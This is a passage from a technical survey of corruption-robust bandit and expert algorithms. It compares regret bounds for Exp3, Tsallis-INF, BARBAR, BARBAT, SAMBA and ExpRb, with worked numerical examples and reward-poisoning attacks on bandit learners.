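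**Convex losses.** The same argument works for Sachs and colleagues with a different constant. Their adversary adds a function to the loss in each round, and C is the sum over rounds of that function's largest gradient. If the learner's set has diameter D, a function whose gradient never exceeds g changes by at most Dg across the set, so true and observed regret differ by at most DC. Their bound for observed regret is of order Dσ√T + D√(GC), where σ measures the noise in the gradients and G is the largest gradient. Converting it to true regret adds DC, which exceeds D√(GC) when C is larger than G. A single badly corrupted round can make C that large.

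**Two-stage decisions.** Jiang's bound is harder to convert because the parameters in his model also determine which allocations are allowed. A planner who trusted a false report may have chosen an allocation that the true constraints rule out. The planner's regret on the true parameters is then undefined until a designer decides what an infeasible allocation costs. If every decision stays feasible under the true parameters, W altered periods could change the regret by at most 4W, since the second-stage cost lies between −1 and 1 and each altered period could change each policy's cost by at most 2.

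### What conversion does to a bound

Converting a bound that is already linear in C only increases the constant. Gupta and colleagues' bound on true regret includes a term KC, and adding 2C to get a bound on observed regret does not change the order.

Conversion weakens a √C bound on observed regret much more. With N = 10 experts, a gap of Δ = 0.1, C = 1,000, natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, log N/Δ is about 23 and √(C log N/Δ) is about 152, so the bound on observed regret is about 175. Adding 2C gives 2,175 for true regret. The added term makes up more than nine tenths of the converted bound, which grows linearly in C and so loses the advantage of the original's √C growth.

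Amir and colleagues' bound on true regret, log N/Δ + C, gives 1,023 with the same constants, so it is worth looking for a direct bound on the kind of regret you need before converting another. Converting this bound to observed regret gives 3,023, about seventeen times Ito's 175. Ito calls his bound properly stronger because it implies a bound of order log N/Δ + C on true regret, while a linear bound on true regret doesn't imply a √C bound on observed regret.

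Setting constants to 1 makes rates easier to compare but can mislead anyone who wants an actual number. The next table uses the papers' stated constants for the same 10 experts.

| Source of the bound | Bound | Kind of regret | Value | Value for true regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants set to 1 | log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) | Observed | 175 | 2,175 |
| Ito, step size adapted to the spread of past losses | 16 log N/Δ + 4√((3 log N + C) log N/Δ) + 3 log N | Observed | 984 | 2,984 |
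| Ito, step size shrinking with time | 33 + 100 log N/Δ + 10√(C log N/Δ) | Observed | 3,853 | 5,853 |
| Amir and colleagues, fixed step size set from a known gap | 4 log N/Δ + 4C | True | 4,092 | 4,092 |

After conversion, Ito's bound is still better than Amir and colleagues' for one version of the algorithm but worse for the other. These bounds are upper limits and may be higher than necessary, so they don't show which algorithm would do better in practice. For the version whose step size shrinks with time, Ito also quotes a worst-case bound of √(2T log N) + (log N)/8, which holds whatever the adversary does. This is below the corruption bound of 3,853 until T reaches about 3.2 million, so the corruption bound adds nothing in shorter runs.

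The 4C in the last row began as a conversion term of 2C. Amir and colleagues add 2C to reach true regret, but their bound still contains half of the true regret. They move that half to the other side and multiply by 2, which turns 2C into 4C. The published bound already includes the conversion, so a reader who wants true regret does not need to add 2C again.

The remaining common case is a bound of order √T on observed regret, which adversarial bandit algorithms have at any level of corruption. Converted to true regret, it becomes √T + 2C. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bound rises from 1,000 to 3,000, which may still be useful, but it no longer is once C is of order T. If every wrong arm is worse by 0.1, playing wrong arms in all million rounds gives a true regret of 100,000. The converted bound reaches that figure at C = 49,500, so corruption of less than 5% of T makes the guarantee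 meaningless. The next section considers whether a better argument could avoid this loss.

### From pseudo-regret to the regret of one run

The fourth check is whether the regret is an average over runs, because these papers use "pseudo-regret" in two ways. Wang et al. and Ito use it for an average over all runs. Gupta et al. and Amir et al. use it for the sum of μ* − μ(aₜ) in a single run, which still varies with the learner's choices. A high-probability bound only makes sense for the second quantity.

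Realised regret, which uses the actual rewards and the arm that did best in hindsight, also includes the luck of individual draws. Gupta and colleagues show in an appendix how to convert a bound on pseudo-regret into one on realised regret, with both measured on true rewards. They assume that pseudo-regret in a run is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ, and that B is at least 1/Δ.

1. Keep the truly best arm as the comparator and replace means by actual rewards. Luck matters only in rounds where the learner played another arm, since otherwise the learner and the comparator receive the same reward. Each such round adds at least Δ to the pseudo-regret, so there are at most B/Δ of them. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of fair random steps can drift, then bounds the added luck by √((B/Δ) ln(1/δ)).
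2. Replace the truly best arm by the arm that did best in hindsight. Another arm has to make up a deficit of at least ΔT by luck alone, which is unlikely in a long run. If Δ is at least √(ln(K/δ)/T), this step adds nothing. In a shorter run it adds at most (1/Δ) ln(K/δ).

Together these steps hold with probability at least 1 − 3δ. With K = 10, Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.01, a million rounds and B = 1,000, the first step adds about 215 and the second adds nothing, so realised regret is at most about 1,215 with probability at least 97%. The appendix omits some constants, and a more careful version of Azuma's inequality would raise the 215 to about 300.

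Gupta and colleagues also state a simpler final bound, B(1 + √ln(1/δ) + ln(K/δ)), which is about 10,000 here. This is good enough for a rate, but for a numerical bound it is better to use the two steps separately. Realised regret on observed rewards is at most 2C more than realised regret on true rewards, since the proof above applies to each individual run.

A high-probability bound on regret converts easily to a bound on average regret. Gupta and colleagues set the failure probability δ to 1/T. Since regret never exceeds T, the runs where the bound fails add at most 1 to the average.

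An average bound gives weaker information about single runs. True regret is never negative, so if it averages 2,175, at most one run in ten can exceed 21,750. Observed regret can be negative, so its average gives no such limit. Half the runs could have an observed regret of 5,000 and the other half −4,650, and the average would still be 175. A designer who worries about bad runs should therefore convert an average bound to true regret before drawing conclusions about single runs, or look for a high-probability bound instead.

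One paper can contain both types of bound. Most of Wang and colleagues' bounds are high-probability bounds on realised regret, but two of their bounds for an unknown attack budget, of orders √(KC)·T^(2/3) and KC√T up to logarithmic factors, are on expected pseudo-regret.

### When the adversary sees the arm first

Many proofs replace the reward of the arm actually drawn by an average over the learner's probabilities. If pₜ(a) is the probability of playing arm a in round t, the usual identity is

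E[r̃ₜ(aₜ)] = E[Σₐ pₜ(a) r̃ₜ(a)].

It holds against a weak adversary, whose altered rewards are independent of the learner's draw once the arm probabilities are fixed. Ito points out that it can fail when the adversary chooses its corruption after seeing which arm was drawn, because the altered rewards can then depend on it.

Suppose two arms always have a true reward of 1 and the learner plays each with probability 1/2. After the learner picks an arm, the adversary sets that arm's reward to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The learner observes 0 in every round, but the right-hand side of the identity is 1/2 because one altered reward is 0 and the other is 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the formula gives a total reward of 500, while the observed total is 0.

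Under a strong adversary, a bound on regret in the averaged form therefore doesn't limit the regret on the rewards the learner observed. The 2C step can't fix this, because it starts from the observed rewards of the arms the learner played.

True rewards don't have this problem because the environment draws them without regard to the learner's choice. Averaging over pₜ therefore gives the correct expected true reward even when the adversary moves last. In the example, both sides are 1 in every round. The strong adversary can still raise true regret by showing the learner false observations, and an algorithm that relies on random draws for protection may need a new proof.

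## How low true and observed regret can go

An adversary with budget C can impose a true regret of order C on any algorithm, even one that knows C in advance. Observed regret can be much lower. The best algorithms keep its average over runs to a logarithmic term plus a term of order √C.

### True regret must grow linearly in C

Gupta and colleagues prove the linear lower bound with the swapped arms described earlier, which always give rewards of 1 and 0, but limit the swaps to the first 2C rounds. In each of those rounds, a swap happens with probability 1/2 and adds 1 to the corruption, so the expected total is C.

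With C = 500, the attack lasts 1,000 rounds. Whichever arm is good, the learner sees each arm give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it plays arm 1 in the same average number of rounds, n. Its expected true regret is 1,000 − n if arm 1 is good and n if arm 2 is good. These add up to 1,000, so at least one is 500 or more. This holds even if the learner knows C or sees the rewards of both arms, as in the expert problem.

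A learner that plays each arm half the time still has about zero observed regret in these rounds because, as shown earlier, its observed regret of +250 from the clean rounds cancels the −250 from the corrupted ones.

Because of this cancellation, the lower bound doesn't contradict the guarantees of adversarial bandit algorithms. Exp3, the standard example, plays each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with the arm's estimated total reward. Its observed regret is of order √T at any level of corruption. The bound is √(2KT ln K), or about 53 for two arms and 1,000 rounds. The learner above has an observed regret well below that bound, but its true regret is 500. Its clean-rounds regret is about 250, so clean-rounds regret must grow linearly too, and no algorithm can keep it to order √T at every level of corruption.

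The budget in this proof varies from run to run, but an adversary with a fixed budget can do the same damage. If it shows a reward of 0.5 for both arms, each round uses 0.5 of the budget, so a budget of 500 again lasts for 1,000 rounds. Amir and colleagues use a simpler attack that changes one expert's loss by the full 1, so a budget of C lasts only C rounds and the lower bound is C/2.

The gap can also be small. If two arms have fixed rewards that differ by Δ, the adversary can move both rewards by Δ/2 to their midpoint. The budget then lasts 2C/Δ rounds. A learner that can't tell the arms apart plays the wrong one in half of those rounds and loses Δ each time, for a total of C. A smaller gap reduces the loss from each mistake but lets the attack last longer.

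### Experts: the same rate for good and crude algorithms

In the experts setting, the bound of order log N/Δ + C that Amir and colleagues prove on true regret is the best possible up to a constant factor. The attack above forces any algorithm to have true regret of order C, and regret of order log N/Δ is unavoidable even without corruption.

A linear term in C is not hard to achieve, however. Follow-the-leader picks the expert with the lowest observed total loss so far. With two experts, the better one's true lead after t rounds is about Δt, and the adversary can distort the difference between their totals by at most 2C. Ignoring random fluctuations in the losses, follow-the-leader therefore picks the better expert after about 2C/Δ rounds, and its earlier mistakes add at most about 2C to its regret.

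Follow-the-leader and exponential weights differ more clearly in observed regret than in true regret. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary can give the current leader a loss of 1 and the other expert a loss of 0. Follow-the-leader then loses C, while each expert loses about C/2, so the algorithm's observed regret is about C/2. Ito describes the √C bound for exponential weights as the first theoretical evidence that they withstand corruption better than follow-the-leader.

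Even exponential weights can have a worse rate if the step size enters in the wrong place. Amir and colleagues compare two versions with a shrinking step size:

- Follow-the-regularised-leader recomputes every weight from the expert's total observed loss, using the current step size for the whole total.
- Online mirror descent multiplies the previous weight by a factor for the latest loss, so an early loss keeps the large step size that applied when it arrived.

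Both methods are near-optimal without corruption, but early false losses have a lasting influence on online mirror descent, and its true regret can reach order C/Δ when the number of experts is fixed. When the gap Δ is 0.1, C/Δ is ten times C.

### The self-bounding constraint

The √C bound on observed regret comes from an argument about how often the learner can be wrong. Let W be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays something other than the truly best arm a*, and let R be its expected observed regret against a*. The self-bounding constraint, which Ito takes from Zimmert and Seldin, requires every algorithm in the environment to satisfy

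R ≥ ΔW − C.

In words, a learner that often plays the wrong arm must have high regret, apart from an allowance of C.

Without corruption, each wrong play costs at least Δ on average, so the constraint holds with no allowance at all. With corruption, true regret is still at least ΔW, and observed regret can be lower than true regret by at most 2C. Corrupted stochastic rewards therefore satisfy

R ≥ ΔW − 2C.

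Ito writes C where this argument gives 2C, which doesn't change the rate. But the factor of 2 can't be dropped in general. In the earlier example where both arms appeared to give a reward of 0.6, the learner that always played B had R = 0 and ΔW = 200, with a corruption of only 100.

The factor of 2 also changes the explicit bounds in the previous section. Those bounds, 984 and 3,853 for 10 experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, were calculated using C in Ito's formulas. Replacing C with 2C raises them to about 1,235 and 4,480.

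### From the constraint to √C

The constraint limits regret from below. Ito combines it with an upper bound that also depends on W:

1. Start from a bound R ≤ √(AW) + B that holds on the observed losses whatever the adversary does. Exponential weights satisfy one with A = 16 log N and B = 2 log N + 1/2 if the step size adapts to the spread of past losses. W appears because a learner that puts nearly all its probability on one expert faces almost no spread.
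2. Rearrange the constraint to limit the number of wrong plays: W ≤ (R + 2C)/Δ.
3. Substitute this into the upper bound: R ≤ √(A(R + 2C)/Δ) + B.
4. Solve for R. The root is at most √(AR/Δ) + √(2AC/Δ), and √(AR/Δ) is at most R/2 + A/(2Δ). Moving R/2 to the left and doubling gives R ≤ A/Δ + 2√(2AC/Δ) + 2B.

For experts, A and B are of order log N, so observed regret is of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ).

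Ito's version of steps 3 and 4 combines the inequalities with an adjustable weight, which gives better constants. With an allowance of C, the result is A/Δ + B + √(A(B + C)/Δ). The last denominator in the printed theorem is 2Δ, but the algebra in its proof gives Δ, and the corollary for exponential weights is consistent with Δ.

The derivation also shows why true regret doesn't improve in the same way. Corruption can cause roughly 2C/Δ extra wrong plays. Observed regret grows only with the square root of that number, but each wrong play adds at least Δ to true regret, so together they add at least roughly 2C.

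**Bandits.** The same argument works when the learner sees only one reward per round. Ito credits the result to Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF algorithm. In each round, it chooses the arm probabilities that minimise the estimated total loss plus a penalty, which stops the probabilities from concentrating on one arm too quickly. If every worse arm has gap Δ, its observed regret is of order

K log T/Δ + √(CK log T/Δ),

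and it is also of order √(KT) however much the adversary corrupts.

Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022) describe the general pattern in *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds*. If the self-bounding argument gives a bound of R₀ without corruption, it typically gives R₀ + √(CR₀) with corruption. Lowering R₀ therefore also lowers the corruption term.

Their own algorithm lowers R₀ when the arms' rewards vary little. For example, with nine worse arms, each with a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, their bound for a long run without corruption is about 24 log T, while the bound they list for the basic version of Tsallis-INF is 364 log T. This makes R₀ about fifteen times smaller and, if the hidden constants are similar, the √(CR₀) term about four times smaller.

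### An attack that reaches the √C rate

An adversary that wants high observed regret should shrink the observed gap between experts to a small value g rather than to zero, because if the experts look identical, every choice earns the same observed reward. Telling N experts apart takes about log N/g² rounds, and a wrong choice loses g in each of them, so the observed regret is about log N/g. A smaller g therefore raises the regret, but the adversary has to keep the gap small for longer, using nearly Δ of corruption per round. It reaches its corruption limit C when Δ log N/g² = C, which gives g = √(Δ log N/C).

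Ito proves the lower bound with this instance. Suppose there are 10 experts and C = 1,000. The best expert has a loss of 1 in 40% of rounds, and the others have a loss of 1 in 50%. The adversary raises the best expert's loss rate to about 48.5% for 10,000 rounds, which shrinks its advantage over the others from 0.1 to about 0.015 per round.

| Over the 10,000 rounds | Per wrong choice | If every choice is wrong |
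|---|---|---|
| Observed regret | 0.015 | 152 |
| True regret | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The difference of 848 is the amount of corruption the adversary uses, measured here by the change in expected losses. Observed regret is low because the adversary has made the best expert look only slightly better than the rest.

An algorithm that is wrong in every round has regret of 152, but a real one may do better. The lemma behind the proof guarantees only 1/256 of that, or about 0.6. The instance therefore shows how fast observed regret must grow, but gives almost no information about how large it is at these values.

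For bandits, Ito's lower bound is of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ), while the upper bound for Tsallis-INF is of order (K log T)/Δ + √(CK log T/Δ). Ito conjectures that the lower bound can be raised to match the upper bound for algorithms that do reasonably well on every stochastic instance.

### BARBAR, BARBAT and SAMBA

Adding 2C to Tsallis-INF's bound gives a bound on true regret of order K log T/Δ + C, because the √(CK log T/Δ) term is at most the average of C and K log T/Δ. This matches the best possible rate. Other algorithms have direct bounds on true regret and need less computation per round.

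Gupta and colleagues designed **BARBAR**, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse", to retry arms that had looked bad. It divides the run into epochs and does the following in epoch m:

1. It estimates each arm's gap from the previous epoch's rewards alone, and never lets the estimate fall below 2^−(m−1).
2. It allots each arm a number of plays proportional to 1/(estimated gap)².
3. It adds up the allotments to get the length of the epoch, then draws an arm at random in each round, with probabilities in proportion to the allotments.

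The random draws protect rarely played arms from a weak adversary. An arm with 1% of the allotted plays receives, on average, 1% of the corruption aimed at it. With high probability, a corruption of c in an epoch of n rounds therefore shifts any arm's average reward by at most about 2c/n, plus sampling error.

The damage also fades. The influence of one epoch's corruption on later gap estimates falls by a factor of eight per epoch, while the largest possible allotment grows only fourfold. The total effect on one arm is therefore a constant multiple of c. With K arms, this gives a true regret of order

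KC + Σₐ (log T/Δ(a)) · log(K log T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the sum runs over the worse arms. Setting δ = 1/T turns it into a bound on the average, with a log² T in the second term.

BARBAR greatly improved on the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues, which runs several copies of an elimination algorithm at different speeds and lets the slower copies override the faster ones. The slower copies are exposed to little corruption because the learner rarely uses them. The corruption term in this algorithm's regret bound is of order KC Σₐ 1/Δ(a), up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms and nine gaps of 0.1, that term is 900C, compared with 10C for BARBAR.

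A tighter analysis could not remove the factor of K from BARBAR's bound. Gupta and colleagues describe an attack on an instance where one arm always pays 1 and the others pay 0. After a few clean epochs, the good arm gets almost all the plays. The adversary then shows the good arm's reward as 0 for one whole epoch, using a total corruption of C. All the arms now look equally good, so BARBAR gives each of them the maximum allotment. The next epoch becomes about K times as long as it would have been, and each of the K − 1 bad arms gets on the order of C plays.

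They also show that the K disappears if the learner knows any one of C, the smallest gap, or the best arm's mean reward. They leave open whether it can disappear without this knowledge.

The BARBAT algorithm, from Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), removes the K by fixing the length of every epoch in advance. Each arm is allotted at most 1/K of the rounds, and the arm that looked best in the previous epoch gets the rounds left over. False rewards can still mislead the algorithm about which arm is best, but they can't lengthen the next epoch.

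A rough calculation shows why this is enough. A corruption of c in an epoch of n rounds can hide gaps of order c/n. The next epoch is between 4 and about 4.7 times as long, so mistakes due to the corruption add at most a few times n · c/n = c to the regret in total, however many arms there are.

Trusting one arm this much is risky when it looks best by luck alone, so BARBAT makes the allowed probability of a bad estimate smaller in each epoch. Its expected true regret is of order

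C + Σₐ log T log(KT)/Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ.

The last term is the extra regret due to the fixed epochs. It doesn't grow with T, and for ten arms and a gap of 0.1 it is about 1,060 with its constant set to 1.

Hu and Chen say that this settles the open question, but they may not have been the first to settle it. A comparison table in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* lists two earlier algorithms derived from BARBAR that have a corruption term of C. One is for cooperating learners, and Hu and Chen's table gives its corruption term as VC for V learners, which is C for a single learner. Hu and Chen's logarithmic term is smaller than the cooperative algorithm's when some arms have large gaps, because it uses each arm's gap instead of K times the reciprocal of the smallest gap.

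The policy-gradient paper, also from 2025, analyses an existing algorithm called SAMBA under corruption. SAMBA stores one probability per arm. When it plays an arm other than the one with the highest probability, the played arm's probability rises in proportion to the reward. When it plays the arm with the highest probability, the reward lowers the probabilities of all the others. Each round takes only a few arithmetic operations per arm.

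The algorithm computes its next probabilities from only the current ones and the latest play and reward, so it stores no history that the adversary could corrupt. A single corruption distorts the probabilities, but the analysis shows that they recover after a number of rounds proportional to the corruption's size.

Summaries of SAMBA's regret bound differ, even within the paper. The introduction gives log T + C, but the theorem gives

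K log T/Δ + C/Δ,

and the abstract and the comparison table agree with the theorem. The paper calls the algorithm asymptotically optimal because the corruption term is linear in C. This is correct if the gap is a fixed constant. At a gap of 0.1, however, the corruption term is 10C, the same as BARBAR's with ten arms and ten times BARBAT's.

The theorem also treats SAMBA's step size α as a constant, although α must be less than Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's mean reward. For r* = 0.7 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/6. The bound without corruption contains K log T/(αΔ), so in this example its leading term is at least six times K log T/Δ. For small gaps, the term grows like 1/Δ². A designer also needs to know a lower bound on Δ to choose a safe α.

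The logarithmic term in SAMBA's bound has one factor of log T instead of BARBAT's two, so SAMBA suits long runs with little corruption and gaps that aren't too small. BARBAT's bound is better when corruption is heavy. Neither improves on Tsallis-INF's rate for true regret, so one would choose them because they need less computation. Hu and Chen add that BARBAT extends more easily to learners that work in parallel or update only in batches.

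### A near-linear lower bound on observed regret

Lykouris and colleagues prove a lower bound that seems to rule out the upper bound of order √C on Tsallis-INF's observed regret. Their bound applies to any algorithm, including Tsallis-INF, whose pseudo-regret is at most of order log T/Δ on every stochastic instance with two arms. For some corruption level C between two chosen powers of T, there is an instance on which such an algorithm's observed regret is of order C with constant probability.

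The proof exploits how rarely such an algorithm checks an arm that looks bad.

1. Let arm B have a mean of 0.5 and let arm A appear to have a mean of 0.5 − Δ. The algorithm can play A only about log T/Δ² times in the whole run.
2. Divide part of the run into intervals, each three times as long as the one before. There are on the order of log T of them, so in at least one, from round C to round 3C, the algorithm plays A only a constant number of times on average.
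3. Now let A's true mean be 0.5 + Δ, but corrupt its rewards in the first C rounds so that it appears to be 0.5 − Δ.
4. With constant probability, the algorithm plays A so rarely between rounds C and 3C that it doesn't notice the change.

In such a run, the learner gains about ΔC on A during the attack and loses about 2ΔC afterwards, so its observed regret is about ΔC.

The upper and lower bounds are compatible because the lower bound is about the regret of individual runs, while the √C upper bound is about pseudo-regret, where runs with negative regret can offset runs with positive regret. For example, suppose Δ = 0.1, the attack lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner plays B until it detects that A is better, which happens at round 1,000 in half the runs and at round 3,000 in the other half.

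| Learner switches to A at | Observed regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1,000 | −100 | 100 |
| Round 3,000 | 100 | 300 |
| Average | 0 | 200 |

The average observed regret is zero, although half the runs have a regret of 100. Lykouris and colleagues also bound the average of the positive part, which counts negative regret as zero and would be 50 here. This bound applies to algorithms whose regret without corruption grows more slowly than log² T, and its rate is only slightly below linear. Lykouris and colleagues suggest pseudo-regret as a way to avoid the linear rate.

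True regret, by contrast, is positive in both kinds of run, and its lower bound applies to every algorithm, regardless of how well the algorithm does without corruption. The SAMBA analysis cites Lykouris and colleagues for a linear lower bound on true regret. Their paper supports this bound in a short remark on uncorrupted rewards, where the adversary makes two arms look identical for C rounds and so forces a regret of C/2.

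### Upper and lower bounds by benchmark

The table omits constants and applies when T is large and every worse arm or expert has the same gap Δ. In shorter runs, the averaged observed regret can also be limited to order √(T log N) for experts and √(KT) for bandits. For clean-rounds regret, C is the number of altered rounds.

| Benchmark | Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
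| True regret | Experts | log N/Δ + C | log N/Δ + C | Exponential weights, shrinking step size |
| True regret | Bandits | K log T/Δ + C | K log T/Δ + C | Tsallis-INF, after conversion |
| True regret | Bandits | K log T/Δ + C | K log² T/Δ + C | BARBAT |
| True regret | Bandits | K log T/Δ + C | K log T/Δ + C/Δ, with α treated as constant | SAMBA |
| Clean-rounds regret | Bandits | C | K log² T/Δ + KC | BARBAR |
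| Observed regret, averaged over runs | Experts | log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) | log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) | Exponential weights, shrinking or adaptive step size |
| Observed regret, averaged over runs | Bandits | K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) | K log T/Δ + √(CK log T/Δ) | Tsallis-INF |
| Observed regret in a single run | Bandits | C with constant probability, if regret without corruption is of order log T/Δ | K log² T/Δ + KC with high probability | BARBAR |

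## What adversarial bandit algorithms guarantee when only the feedback is corrupted

An adversarial bandit algorithm keeps its observed regret to order √T on any sequence of rewards, including one that somebody has tampered with. Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, remark that the standard adversarial model already covers an attacker who commits to every change before the learner draws an arm. This is correct for observed regret but not for true regret, because an attacker can use the algorithm's guarantee to steer it towards a bad arm.

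### Exp3 and the losses it observes

Exp3 keeps one weight per arm, starting at 1, and plays each arm with probability proportional to its weight. After it plays an arm with probability p and observes a loss ℓ, it multiplies that arm's weight by exp(−ηℓ/p), where η is the step size, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Dividing by p compensates for the rounds in which the arm's loss is hidden. If Exp3 plays an arm 10% of the time, it observes a tenth of that arm's losses and counts each of them ten times, so its estimate of the total is right on average. The regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, and choosing η to minimize this gives the earlier bound of √(2KT ln K).

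The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so it holds for whatever sequence the algorithm observes. Neither the algorithm nor the proof refers to the true losses when they differ from the observed ones.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) describes an attacker that sits between the environment and the learner. The attacker sees which arm the learner played and the resulting loss, and can replace that loss with another number between 0 and 1. Before the run starts, the attacker fixes a rule that gives the altered loss of every arm in every round. The learner observes only the loss of the arm it plays, so its observations are the same as in an ordinary run where the altered losses are the real ones. Its regret guarantee therefore holds for the altered losses.

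### A low observed regret can force a high true regret

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to play a target arm whose true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm.

1. When the learner plays the target, the attacker leaves the loss alone.
2. When the learner plays any other arm, the attacker raises the loss to 1.
3. On the altered losses the target is now the best arm, and each play of another arm adds at least ρ to the observed regret.
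4. If the algorithm's observed regret is at most MTᵅ, where M is a constant and α is below 1, it can play the other arms at most MTᵅ/ρ times on average.

Ma and Zhou's theorem states this result and the same limit of MTᵅ/ρ on the attacker's total changes. The limit holds because the attacker changes a loss only when the learner plays another arm, and no change exceeds 1.

Suppose two arms have true losses of 0.2 and 0.5 in every round, and a learner plays a million rounds with an observed regret of at most √T = 1,000. An attacker who wants the learner to play the worse arm raises the better arm's observed loss to 1 and leaves the other at 0.5. Each play of the better arm then adds 0.5 to the observed regret, so the learner plays it at most 2,000 times on average. It plays the worse arm in the other rounds, at least 998,000 on average, and loses 0.3 more than necessary in each, for a true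 regret of at least 299,400. With Exp3's proven bound of about 1,665 in place of 1,000, the learner plays the better arm at most 3,330 times and the true regret is still at least 299,000.

An attacker needs less corruption to mislead an algorithm with a stronger guarantee on the observed losses. The altered losses in this example are constant, so an algorithm for stochastic bandits does very well on them. By the bound quoted earlier, UCB1 would play the better arm only about 330 times, and the attacker would change the losses by a total of about 265. Tsallis-INF, which had the best rate for true regret in the previous section, is also vulnerable because it has a √T guarantee on the losses it observes.

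If the target arm's true loss is 1 in some or all rounds, raising the other arms' losses is not enough. The attacker then also lowers the target's loss, to at most 1 − t^(α+ε−1) in round t, where ε is a number the attacker chooses. With α = 1/2 and ε = 1/4, the target looks better than the other arms by 0.1 in round 10,000 and by about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. This advantage shrinks slowly enough that the learner still mostly plays the target, but fast enough that the total corruption stays sublinear. The total corruption and the number of plays of other arms are then both of order T^(3/4).

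Ma and Zhou also prove that the first attack uses nearly as little corruption as possible. An attacker who must succeed against every algorithm with regret of order Tᵅ needs total corruption of order Tᵅ against at least one of them, such as Exp3 with a small step size. For targets whose loss can reach 1, a gap remains between this lower bound and the corruption their attack uses.

### Why the 2C inequality still holds

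In the worked example, true regret exceeds observed regret by almost 300,000, although the attacker changed the learner's feedback very little. The attacker raised at most 2,000 losses from 0.2 to 1, so the pulled-arm corruption is at most 1,600, below the theorem's general limit of 2,000. If the 2C inequality held for pulled-arm corruption, true regret would be at most 1,000 + 3,200 = 4,200.

C also includes the changes planned for arms the learner didn't play. The attacker's rule raises the better arm's loss by 0.8 in each of the million rounds, so C is 800,000 and the inequality allows a true regret of up to 1,601,000. Most of these changes were never carried out, but they still count because the comparator's observed total depends on them.

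An exact calculation gives the same answer. The learner's observed loss is 998,000 × 0.5 + 2,000 × 1 = 501,000, while the better arm's observed loss over the whole run would be 1,000,000, so the observed regret against the better arm is −499,000. The true regret is 299,400. The difference of 798,400 is the total change planned for the better arm in the 998,000 rounds when the learner played the other one.

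A designer who expects C to be small can still rely on the earlier converted bound of √T + 2C. But an attacker who only has to alter the rewards of arms the learner plays can make C very large with little effort. Fake reviews work this way if reviewers rate only the product the site has just recommended.

### Attacks on Exp3 in simulation

Ma and Zhou simulated the first attack on two arms with true losses of 0 and 0.5, again with the worse arm as the target, and averaged the results over ten trials.

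| Rounds | Share of rounds on the target | Total attack cost | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 0.01 |

Without an attack, Exp3 played the worse arm in 14,500 of the million rounds. Under attack, it played the better arm about that often. As the equivalence predicts, Exp3 learned equally well in both runs, because the altered losses of 1 and 0.5 have the same gap as the true losses of 0 and 0.5 but make the worse arm appear better.

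The 14,500 plays correspond to an observed regret of 7,250. The best step size guarantees a regret of at most 1,665, so the simulation probably used a different one. A better-tuned Exp3 would have given the attacker a higher success rate for less money.

In a harder case, the target had a loss of 1 in every round and the other arm had a loss of 0. The second attack still made Exp3 play the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, for a true regret of 924,000. It changed the observed losses by a total of 114,000, about eight times as much as the first attack.

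### Protection against a known budget

Yang and colleagues study a problem with two adversaries. The first fixes arbitrary true rewards for all arms before the run. The second is a strong adversary with a limited budget. In their example of online routing, traffic conditions set the delay on each path, and an attacker who detects which path a sender is using floods it with dummy packets.

P denotes the second adversary's budget, which limits the pulled-arm corruption. The symbols vary between papers. Yang and colleagues write Φ, Di and Gu write C, and Liu and colleagues write C for the pulled-arm corruption and C∞ for the sum that includes every arm. Substituting a C from one of these papers into the 2C inequality gives a bound that is wrong by a large factor in examples like the one above.

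Yang and colleagues first prove that an attacker can defeat ordinary algorithms, meaning those designed without regard to the attacker that have regret of order √T on every two-armed problem. For any ε between 0 and 1/8, an attacker who can change the observed rewards by a total of order T^(1/2+2ε) can force such an algorithm's regret up to order T^(1−ε). The attacker makes an arm that is better by Δ = T^(−ε) look worse by the same amount, and needs to change the reward only when the learner plays that arm. With a million rounds and ε = 0.1, Δ is about 0.25, the total change is of order 16,000 and the regret is of order 250,000.

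This rules out a bound of order √T + P for an algorithm that does not know P. Such a bound would give regret of order √T when P is zero, so the theorem would apply to the algorithm and contradict the bound. An algorithm can work without knowing the budget P only if its regret is higher when nobody attacks. For example, Wang and colleagues' bound for an unknown budget is of order √(KP)·T^(2/3), which is already about 14,000 at P = 1 with two arms and a million rounds.

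With a known budget, Yang and colleagues' algorithm **ExpRb** achieves regret of order

√(KT log K) + KP log T.

ExpRb is Exp3 with a correction for rarely played arms, where a strong adversary does the most damage. In Exp3, if an arm is played with probability 1%, a false reading of size 1 shifts its estimated total by 100. With a budget of 10, a weak adversary shifts the estimate by 10 on average, and a strong one shifts it by 1,000.

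To compensate, ExpRb records the lowest probability at which it has played each arm. When it plays an arm at a new low, it adds a bonus of up to 1 to the observed reward before dividing by the probability. It then lowers its record, but by no more than a factor of 1 − 1/P at a time, so the arm receives further bonuses if its probability stays low. Together these bonuses offset any amount the attacker could have removed from the arm's estimated total. Their sum, before division by the probabilities, is at most KP log(K/η), which gives the second term of the regret bound.

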